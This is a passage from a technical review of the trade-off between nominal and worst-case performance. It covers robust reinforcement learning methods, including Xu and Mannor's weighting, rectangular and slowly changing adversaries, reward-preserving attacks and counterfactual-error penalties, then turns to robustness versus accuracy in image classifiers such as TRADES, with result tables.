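| Ordinary, with a tuned entropy bonus | Too little exploration |
| Random disturbances of the same size and timing | Any disturbance helps, harmful or not |
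| A fixed adversary from an earlier run | The adversary has to keep changing |
| Undisturbed data, with the adversary in the updates only | Regularisation |
| Full adversarial training | – |

The researchers should choose settings on one group of seeds and report results on another, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with ten new seeds per method. Some tasks should be linear-quadratic problems, where the distance to the optimum is known.

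If ordinary training catches up once it gets the extra time, the baseline was weak. If it doesn't, the researchers can remove the adversary and continue ordinary training from the robust policy. If that policy keeps its lead or improves, it would show that the adversary had led the agent to a good solution that ordinary training misses.

Andam and colleagues ran an experiment close to part of this design. They trained six robust methods with the same network for two million steps each, tuned each method's settings separately, then attacked each agent with 2,328 trained adversaries. Their own method, Advis, reweights ordinary training runs to estimate the reward under the worst false readings. Each cell gives the nominal reward, followed by the lowest reward under attack.

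| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4294 / 1934 | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 |
| WocaR | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |

Advis had the highest reward under attack on every task, and its nominal reward was 16 to 28 percent below the best method's. WocaR had the highest nominal reward on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the lowest reward under attack on both. So a trade-off appears among robust methods once they get equal training and tuning, though each result comes from three seeds. The comparison omits plain PPO, so we can't tell whether any of the six methods would beat an ordinary agent tuned with the same care.

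## How can a learning agent be given a chosen balance between the two?

In mixed H2/H-infinity design, the designer chooses the attenuation level $\gamma$, and the method finds the controller that meets it at the lowest average cost. Most of the learning methods described so far let the designer adjust only the strength of a training adversary. In Tessler and colleagues' work, for example, this strength is the probability $\alpha$ that the adversary replaces the agent's action. The designer picks a strength, trains the agent, and only then sees how the choice affected the agent's two rewards.

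Some methods let the designer specify a balance between average and worst-case performance. They achieve it exactly in small problems with a known model, but are much less dependable when the policy is a neural network.

### A weight on each reward

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), put the balance into the objective itself. Let $P(\pi)$ be a policy's nominal reward and $R(\pi)$ its reward under the worst model in a stated set. The agent maximises

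$$\lambda\,P(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\,R(\pi), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If the short, narrow bridge described earlier is worth 10 in nominal conditions and 2 in the worst case, and the long, wide one is worth 8 and 6, their weighted totals are $2 + 8\lambda$ and $6 + 2\lambda$. The agent therefore takes the long bridge if $\lambda$ is below 2/3 and the short one if it is above.

In a larger problem, it is hard to predict how a weight of $\lambda = 0.7$ will affect the two rewards. Xu and Mannor therefore solve the problem for every $\lambda$ at once. They can do this efficiently if the rewards are uncertain but the transition probabilities are known.

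The trick is to describe a policy by its frequencies $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The nominal reward is then a weighted sum, $\sum r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$. A set of non-negative frequencies belongs to some policy exactly when the visits to each state add up:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \beta \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$ and $\beta$ is the discount factor. These equations are linear. The worst-case reward is the minimum of $\sum r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ over all permitted rewards. If linear inequalities define the permitted rewards in each state, linear programming duality turns that minimum into a maximum over some extra variables with linear constraints. The result is one linear program in which $\lambda$ appears only in the objective.

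The constraints define a many-sided solid, and a linear objective always has an optimum at one of its corners. As $\lambda$ rises, the same corner stays optimal until a neighbouring one becomes better. The algorithm calculates the $\lambda$ at which this happens, moves to the neighbour and repeats, so a single sweep gives the best policy for every $\lambda$. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but the method works well in practice.

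A weighted sum can miss parts of a Pareto front. Suppose an agent has three policies, with nominal and worst-case rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No policy beats another on both measures, yet no weight $\lambda$ selects the third, because its weighted sum is always 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5. Xu and Mannor avoid this by allowing random choices. An agent that tosses a coin between the first two policies averages at least 5 on both measures, which is better than (4, 4). Deep reinforcement learning usually produces a single network rather than a random mix of two, so a weighted sum can still miss useful compromises there.

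The paper's numerical example is a machine that gets more expensive to run as it ages. In condition $h$, which ranges from 1 to $n$, the nominal running cost is $\sqrt{h-1}$, and the true cost can differ from it by up to $2h/n$. The operator can replace the machine at any stage for a known price. Because the running cost also becomes less certain with age, a cautious operator has more reason to replace the machine early. Moving from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0$ raises the nominal cost by 12 percent, from 16.79 to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by 12 percent, from 29.28 to 25.68.

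Xu and Mannor also tested each policy on 300 random draws of the running costs. Policies with $\lambda$ near 1 had the lowest mean cost, but did worse on measures that heavily penalise expensive runs. The worst-case term therefore helped a risk-averse operator even though no adversary set the costs.

### When the best action depends on the route

The method fails if the transition probabilities are uncertain, as Xu and Mannor show with a small example. The agent starts in $s_1$ and moves to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with equal probability. From $s_3$ it always moves to $s_5$. From $s_2$ it nominally moves to $s_4$ and receives a reward of 10, but in the worst case it moves to $s_5$. The agent's only choice is in $s_5$, where a safe action gives a reward of 5 and a risky one gives 8 nominally and 4 in the worst case.

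With equal weights on the two rewards, the possible policies come out as follows.

| Action in $s_5$ | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe after $s_2$, risky after $s_3$ | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

The best policy's action in $s_5$ depends on how the agent got there. In the nominal model, the agent never reaches $s_5$ from $s_2$, so taking the safe action after $s_2$ improves the worst case without reducing nominal reward. After $s_3$, the risky action gains 3 in the nominal model and loses only 1 in the worst case.

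Standard algorithms for Markov decision processes work backwards from the end and give each state a single value. That fails in $s_5$ because the two models assign different probabilities to the routes leading there, so the relative weight of nominal and worst-case reward depends on the route taken. A policy may then need a separate rule for every history, and with two possible states per step, there are over a million histories after 20 steps. If only the rewards are uncertain, every route has the same probability in both models, so a single value per state is enough.

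The agent needs a memory because it mixes the two objectives. With only one objective, it could make the same choice every time it reached $s_5$, playing safe if it cared only about the worst case or taking the risk if it cared only about nominal reward.

### Rectangular uncertainty

The two uncertain probabilities in that example vary independently. This is the property that makes pure worst-case problems solvable, and researchers call such sets of models rectangular. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, Grand-Clément (2026) covers two versions. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state. In an sa-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state and action. The worst-case value of a state under an sa-rectangular set then satisfies

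$$v(s) = \max_a\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \beta\,v(s')\big].$$

Robust value iteration starts with a guess for $v$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$, so the values converge to the unique solution.

The drawback is that the adversary has unrealistic freedom. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a start state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the bad one. The second leads to the good state with probability $1 - p$ and otherwise to the bad one. Both states lead back to the start. An agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. An s-rectangular adversary has to use the same $p$ for both actions, so this guarantee holds.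 An sa-rectangular adversary can set $p = 0$ for the first action and $p = 1$ for the second, so that both lead to the bad state. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of zero, so worst-case reward can't be used to choose between policies.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. A rectangular adversary can give the pendulum a heavy weight at one step and a light one at the next. An agent that prepares for this gives up reward to protect against a change that doesn't happen in a real pendulum.

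### Adversaries that change slowly

Their remedy is to describe the environment by a few physical parameters $\psi$ and limit how fast the adversary can change them:

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$$

At $L = 0$ the parameters stay fixed for a whole run, while a large $L$ again lets the adversary choose them freely at every step. To solve the problem, Zouitine and colleagues add $\psi$ to the state, so that the adversary's move is a small change to the current parameters. If the agent can see $\psi$, value iteration converges again.

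A real robot usually can't observe its friction coefficients. Without that information, the calculation may not converge, and there may be no optimal fixed rule based on the visible state. Zouitine and colleagues prove only that a policy's worst-case value drifts slowly over time. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their bound on the drift per step is 9,900 times the change in the transition probabilities plus 100 times the change in the rewards. If the probabilities change by 0.001 per step, the accumulated bound exceeds 100, the largest possible total reward, after eleven steps.

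The experiments used five MuJoCo tasks with three uncertain parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and set $L = 0.001$. The base algorithm was TD3, a successor to DDPG. M2TD3 is a version of TD3 that searches for the worst parameters at every step. The rewards in the table are averaged over the tasks and scaled so that TD3 is at 0 and M2TD3 is at 1.

| Training | Worst case, slow changes | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
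|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M2TD3 with slow adversary | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Same, agent sees parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Slowing the adversary almost tripled M2TD3's average improvement over TD3 and left its overall worst case with fixed parameters unchanged, but the worst-case results differed widely between tasks. On Ant, M2TD3's worst-case improvement disappeared with the slower adversary (−0.06 against 1), while on HalfCheetah it grew by half. The averages cover 1,000 combinations of parameters, so they are a broader measure than nominal reward. They also come from a single training value of $L$, so they don't show how the balance changes with $L$.

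### Attacks that leave part of the reward within reach

A limit on speed applies equally in every situation, although some are far more dangerous than others. If an attack blinds an agent halfway across a narrow bridge, the task becomes impossible and the agent learns nothing. In an open field, the same attack may be harmless. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) adjust the attack to the situation.

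For each state and action, let $Q_{\text{nom}}$ be the highest total reward that any policy can still earn without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the highest that any policy can earn under the strongest attack. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if the highest reward that a policy adapted to it can earn, $Q_\xi$, satisfies

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

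The attack must therefore leave the agent able to recover a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap. At $\alpha = 0$ the adversary is unrestricted, and at $\alpha = 1$ it can do no lasting harm. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in Tessler and colleagues' method.

If the adversary pushes every value down to this floor, the agent compares actions by $\alpha Q_{\text{nom}} + (1-\alpha) Q_{\text{worst}}$. This is Xu and Mannor's weighted sum with $\lambda = \alpha$, applied to each decision instead of the whole policy. The agent switches from its nominal favourite $a$ to a safer action $a'$ when

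$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a') - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \ >\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\big(Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a')\big).$$

The agent accepts a nominal loss only if the worst-case gain exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times that loss. That factor is 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.3$, 1 at 0.5 and 1.5 at 0.6. The long bridge gains 4 in the worst case and loses 2 nominally, so the agent takes it for any $\alpha$ below 2/3, as before.

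The rule is approximate because the available attacks may not lower a value all the way to its floor. If the values of $a$ and $a'$ end up $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_{a'}$ above their floors, the right-hand side has an added correction of $(\varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_{a'})/(1-\alpha)$. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but its derivation gives the sign used here.) The correction shrinks to zero as the permitted attacks get weaker.

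The rule also has no effect if the adversary is too strong. If the adversary can destroy all reward everywhere, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the same for every action, so the agent keeps its nominal policy at any $\alpha$ above zero. Schott and colleagues point out that such training may still teach a neural network to recover from disturbances, but it won't teach the network to take safer routes. The designer therefore has to choose the adversary's maximum strength and $\alpha$ together.

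An exact solution is hard to compute even for small problems with a known model. The floors come from two separate problems, one with no attack and one with the strongest attack, and in general no single environment has those floors as its values. Schott and colleagues' algorithm for this case adjusts the attack strengths slowly while updating the values quickly, and it converges only to a local solution. In a small grid world with a strong adversary, ordinary robust value iteration avoided the path to the goal, while their algorithm reached the goal at $\alpha = 0.3$.

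For neural networks, the algorithm chooses an attack's direction and strength separately. A standard gradient method picks the direction. An additional network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow an attack of each strength, and the algorithm calculates the floor from the estimates for no attack and for the maximum attack. It then tries 40 strengths, each three-quarters of the one before, and sets the limit at the largest one whose estimated reward stays above the floor. The actual strength is drawn at random, with 99 percent of draws below the limit. The average draw is only about a fifth of the limit, so the training is milder than $\alpha$ suggests. The agent learns against these attacks while the critic keeps learning from the agent's new experience.

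Schott and colleagues ran their experiments on HalfCheetah with attacks on observations. They took a SAC agent trained for 20 million steps and trained it under attack for another 30 million. Agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across a wide range of test strengths, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection, but the agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward at every test strength and with true readings. Under two other kinds of attack, some fixed-strength agents slightly beat it at particular strengths but did worse than it at others.

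These results come from one task with three seeds, and Schott and colleagues report them only as curves. They also searched over more settings for their method ($\alpha$ and two strength limits) than for the random-strength agents (one limit). The test attacks were of the same gradient type as the training attacks. On similar tasks, agents that resisted gradient attacks have proved much less robust against learned adversaries, so $\alpha = 0.6$ still needs to be tested against them.

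### Penalising the gap between the two rewards

Another approach leaves the adversary alone and penalises the agent for the reward it would lose. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, define the adversarial counterfactual error as $V - U$, where $V$ is the agent's expected reward with true readings and $U$ its expected reward with falsified ones. The agent maximises $V$ minus $\lambda$ times an estimate of this error. Since

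$$V - \lambda\,(V - U) = (1-\lambda)\,V + \lambda\,U,$$

this would again be a weighted sum of the two rewards if the estimate were exact.

To estimate the error, the agent must guess the true state. It considers states close to the reading and gives more weight to those where the false reading would change its action a lot, since an adversary would have more reason to produce the reading there. The estimate is the sum, over future steps, of the difference between the reward if the reading were true and the reward under this guess. Belaire and colleagues prove a bound showing that the estimate is close to $V - U$ if false readings barely change the predicted next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is informative only if that change is below about 1 percent.

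The table gives the nominal reward, followed by the lowest reward under three attacks.

| Task | PPO | With error penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Nominal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5794 / −388 | 5538 / 4478 | −4.4% |
| Hopper | 4128 / 128 | 3766 / 2580 | −8.8% |
| Walker2d | 5002 / 427 | 5341 / 4931 | +6.8% |
| Ant | 5620 / −121 | 5580 / 3205 | −0.7% |

These are among the best combinations of the two rewards in this literature. Belaire and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ on HalfCheetah, which shows how well it controls the balance between them.

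| $\lambda$ | Nominal reward | Attacked reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5620 | 4897 |
| 0.2 | 5538 | 4986 |
| 0.21 | 5557 | 5002 |
| 0.3 | 4994 | 4731 |
| 0.5 | 4286 | 4021 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.21 slightly lowers nominal reward and slightly raises attacked reward. Raising it further lowers both, so the agent becomes less robust, and by $\lambda = 0.5$ it has lost about a fifth of each. If the weighted sum were optimised exactly, giving attacked reward more weight would never reduce it, so either the estimate or the training must fail at larger $\lambda$.

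Andam and colleagues, whose comparison of six robust methods appeared in the previous section, left this method out because it had not converged after 2 million steps. Their own method, Advis, reweights each recorded run by comparing how likely its actions would have been under the worst false readings with how likely they actually were:

$$\prod_k \frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

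If each ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the estimate depends on a few lucky runs. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each run and gradually increase the size of the false readings.

They tried three objectives: raising the estimated attacked reward, shrinking the squared gap between attacked and nominal reward, and shrinking that gap only when the attacked reward is lower. With any penalty on the gap, there is a risk that the agent closes it by earning less in nominal conditions. No objective was best on every task. Advis faced thousands of learned attackers, a much harder test than the three attacks in Belaire and colleagues' table, so the attacked rewards of the two methods aren't comparable.

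A designer can also postpone the choice of balance until after training. Belaire and colleagues tested a method called Protected, which trains a set of policies, none worse than another in every respect, and then shifts between them according to the reward from each complete run. On HalfCheetah it earned 7,095 with no attack and 4,411 under the strongest attack, compared with 4,777 and 2,331 when it didn't adapt. The original version adapts over 800 runs, and Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't wait for a crash before it changes policy.

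### Guarantees and tendencies

In control, $\gamma$ specifies a guarantee about the finished controller. The engineer can check the guarantee by solving one Riccati equation, and it holds for every disturbance of finite energy as long as the linear model is correct.

Xu and Mannor's $\lambda$ is exact in its own setting, but it sets the relative weight of average and worst-case performance, not a level of either. On the boat, minimising $\lambda$ times the average cost plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the squared peak gives a gain of 0.707 at $\lambda \approx 0.92$ and 0.8 at $\lambda \approx 0.80$. Any $\lambda$ of 0.5 or less gives the H-infinity optimum, so changing $\lambda$ within that half of its range has no effect. An engineer who wants a squared peak of at most 3 can set $\gamma^2 = 3$, whereas with $\lambda$ they have to trace the trade-off curve and find the point that meets the limit.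 Xu and Mannor's algorithm traces this curve, which makes up for most of the inconvenience.

The $\alpha$ of Schott and colleagues guarantees that some policy could still earn the stated share of the reward under the training attacks, but the trained agent may not be that policy. In deep learning, even this guarantee is approximate, because the method uses a learned critic and the agent's own recent policy in place of the best possible rewards. Similarly, the limit $L$ restricts the adversary but does not determine what the agent earns against it.

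The closest counterpart to $\gamma$ is a floor on worst-case reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the nominal reward $J(\pi)$ subject to $J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \ge d$, where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the same policy under the worst false readings. They attach a price $\lambda$ to the floor:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) - d\big)$$

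The penalty weight rises while the agent is below the floor and falls once the agent is above it. Earlier methods with a fixed weight don't make this adjustment, so the same weight can be too high for one task and too low for another. In the earlier example with rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a floor of 3 makes (4, 4) the best choice, although no fixed weight selects it.

Training can't measure $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ directly, so Andam and colleagues use bounds on the gap between the two rewards instead. One is a corrected version of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound. The corrected version averages the shift in action probabilities over states instead of using the shift in the worst state, but its constant is about as large, so in practice the method trains toward the floor without guaranteeing it.

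The designer can still test the finished agent, though this takes more computation than testing a linear controller. Andam and colleagues compared the strongest 5 percent of 432 attacker settings across six kinds of agent and found little overlap, so attackers tuned against one agent can make another look safer than it is. Testing all six took about 8,300 processor-hours per task, and even a search that large gives no worst-case guarantee.

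## Is this the same trade as robustness against accuracy in image classifiers?

Image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to an image's pixels usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Since 2018, researchers have disputed whether this trade-off is unavoidable, as the trade-off in linear control usually is, or comes from too little data and imperfect training. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the permitted changes can alter the real evidence of what an image shows. On the standard image datasets they mostly can't, so better training should in principle recover the lost accuracy.

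A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the most harmful permitted change to each image. Usually, a change is permitted if it alters each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier, so a weak attack makes the estimate too high, as it does with agents.

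### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95 percent of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance one.

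With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 percent of the time. To maximize ordinary accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the average and largely ignore the strong feature.

An adversary that can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, but this change is far too small to flip the strong feature. Under this attack, the classifier that uses the average is right 0.1 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the adversary.

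A better classifier can't avoid the conflict. Suppose the strong feature is misleading in 500 of 10,000 examples. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it gets at least 400 of those 500 right, which it can only do by following the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The adversary can make the other 9,500 examples look just like those 500, but in these the strong feature is correct, so the classifier gets at least 80 percent of them wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 percent.

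In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the ordinary accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the designer gains at most 19 percentage points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy given up, until both reach 95 percent. This rate is constant, whereas on the boat each further reduction in the peak required a larger loss of average performance.

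More data would not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it comes from the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using linear classifiers. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave them none. An ordinary classifier trained only on the more informative pixels was also fairly robust. Adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

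### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error, the share of images it gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the error on unaltered images. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where its answer changes.

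"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which the two goals conflict. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\varepsilon$ that belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100 percent because an adversary can move any point into a neighbouring strip by shifting it at most $\varepsilon$. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error of 50 percent with or without an adversary.

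The decomposition holds for every classifier, including one for which both terms are zero, so it doesn't prove on its own that accuracy and robustness conflict. The conflict in the example comes from the narrow strips. If each strip were much wider than $\varepsilon$ and few points lay near the edges, the accurate classifier would be robust too.

The decomposition is still useful for training. The method based on it, TRADES, minimises

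$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalises wrong labels on ordinary images. The second, weighted by $1/\lambda$, penalises any change in the classifier's output between an image and its most harmful altered version, whether or not the original output was right. This second term resembles the penalty on changes in an agent's action.

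The next table shows the effect of that weight on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ (about 8 steps out of 255). The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per ordinary point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
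| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.7 |

These are 2019 scores for a fairly small network, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. As with the aircraft and the reactor, the last gains in robustness reduce ordinary performance the most for their size, and here they lower ordinary accuracy by more points than they raise robust accuracy. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same range of weights lowered ordinary accuracy only from 99.41 to 99.16 percent and raised robust accuracy from 91.1 to 95.7 percent.

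### A trade-off that unlimited data cannot remove

In this literature, the problem most similar to linear control is linear regression, where the cost is also quadratic and the whole Pareto front has a formula. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies a learner that predicts a number $y = \langle x, \theta_0\rangle + w$ from normally distributed inputs $x$, where $w$ is noise. The adversary can move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ without changing $y$. If the learner uses weights $\theta$, the best attack moves $x$ along $\theta$ and adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ to the size of the prediction error.

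Large weights therefore help the adversary. The Pareto-optimal weights turn out to be a shrunken copy of the true ones, $\theta = c\,\theta_0$ with $c$ between 0 and 1. Measured per parameter, the ordinary risk $S$ (the expected squared error) and the attacked risk $A$ are

$$S = \sigma^2 + (1-c)^2V^2, \qquad A = S + \varepsilon^2c^2V^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\,cV\sqrt{S},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $V^2$ the average squared weight. Setting $\sigma = V = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, as Javanmard and colleagues do in their own example, gives these values:

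| Shrinkage $c$ | Ordinary risk | Attacked risk | Ordinary, against $c=1$ | Attacked, against $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 | +1% | −6% |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 | +4% | −10% |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 | +23% | −14% |

This is almost the boat's table again. The learner here could know $\theta_0$ exactly and would still face the trade-off.

In each of these examples, the conflict arises because the adversary changes the input in a way that ought to change the prediction, while the label stays fixed. In the regression, moving $x$ along $\theta_0$ changes the expected value of $y$. The shifted weak features are real evidence for the other class, and a point moved into the next strip looks like a member of that strip's class. A small change to the pixels of a photograph is not supposed to have this effect, since a person would still give the same answer.

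### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images resemble those examples. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, and found the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each training set. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the classes in the much larger ImageNet collection.

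| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, divided by $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The measurements excluded a few images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN. Distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger still.

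Whenever the last column is above 1, there is a classifier that is right on every image, altered or not. To see why, suppose any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let a classifier choose the class that contains the closest image. If an adversary moves an image by less than $r$, the image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still chooses the right class. The last column is above 1 for all four datasets, though only slightly for SVHN.

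This also explains why classification can avoid a conflict that linear control usually can't. Every constant gain other than LQR's has a higher average cost. But a classifier's accuracy doesn't change when its decision boundary moves through the empty space between two classes, so many classifiers share the highest accuracy and the designer can choose the most robust of them. The boat without its effort penalty was a rare control problem that also avoided the conflict, because one gain was best for both goals.

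Yang and colleagues respond directly to the 2018 example from Tsipras and colleagues. The features in that example have normal distributions, which overlap, and the proof needs an adversary strong enough to move the weak features of one class to the mean of the other. Neither condition holds for the image datasets at the usual $\varepsilon$.

Their theorem assumes that the classifier knows every image each class could contain, but a real classifier has only a finite sample. Images between two classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They noted that people, the usual example of robust and accurate classifiers, score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fine details that people ignore. Even if a perfect robust classifier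 exists, a network that has relied on those details will lose accuracy when robust training stops it from using them.

### Fitting the training images and failing on new ones

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, current training must be failing to find it. Experiments by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest that the failure is mainly in generalizing to new images. Their adversarially trained network labelled 93 percent of attacked training images correctly, so it was large enough to learn the task, unlike the gesture network of Lechner and colleagues. But it labelled only 44 percent of attacked test images correctly. Its accuracy on unattacked images also fell from 99.8 percent on the training set to 83.5 percent on the test set, while the ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell only from 100 to 93.8 percent.

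They then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training and often improves performance on new data. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. The best ordinary network scored 96.7 percent, so dropout recovered about half of the lost ordinary accuracy. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. TRADES improved on both measures but stayed about seven points below ordinary training in ordinary accuracy, while plain adversarial training gained 1.7 points of ordinary accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy.

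The loss also varied widely between datasets. On MNIST, the larger of two networks reached 99.59 percent with TRADES and 99.51 percent with ordinary training, so it lost no accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, a robust network lost 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy, while its robust accuracy rose from 8 to 80 percent. CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers cite most often for the trade-off, had the largest loss of the four.

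### How correct extra data can do harm

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how robust training can reduce accuracy even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. They treat adversarial training as adding altered examples to the training set, and require that each alteration leave the correct label unchanged. The loss of accuracy is surprising because the added examples are all correctly labeled.

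A small regression problem shows why adding correctly labeled altered examples might not improve accuracy. Suppose the training data contain no information about two features, whose true weights are 1 and 0. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. If we add one altered example that correctly shows that the two weights sum to 1, the learner sets both to ½. This halves the error on the first weight, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by ½.

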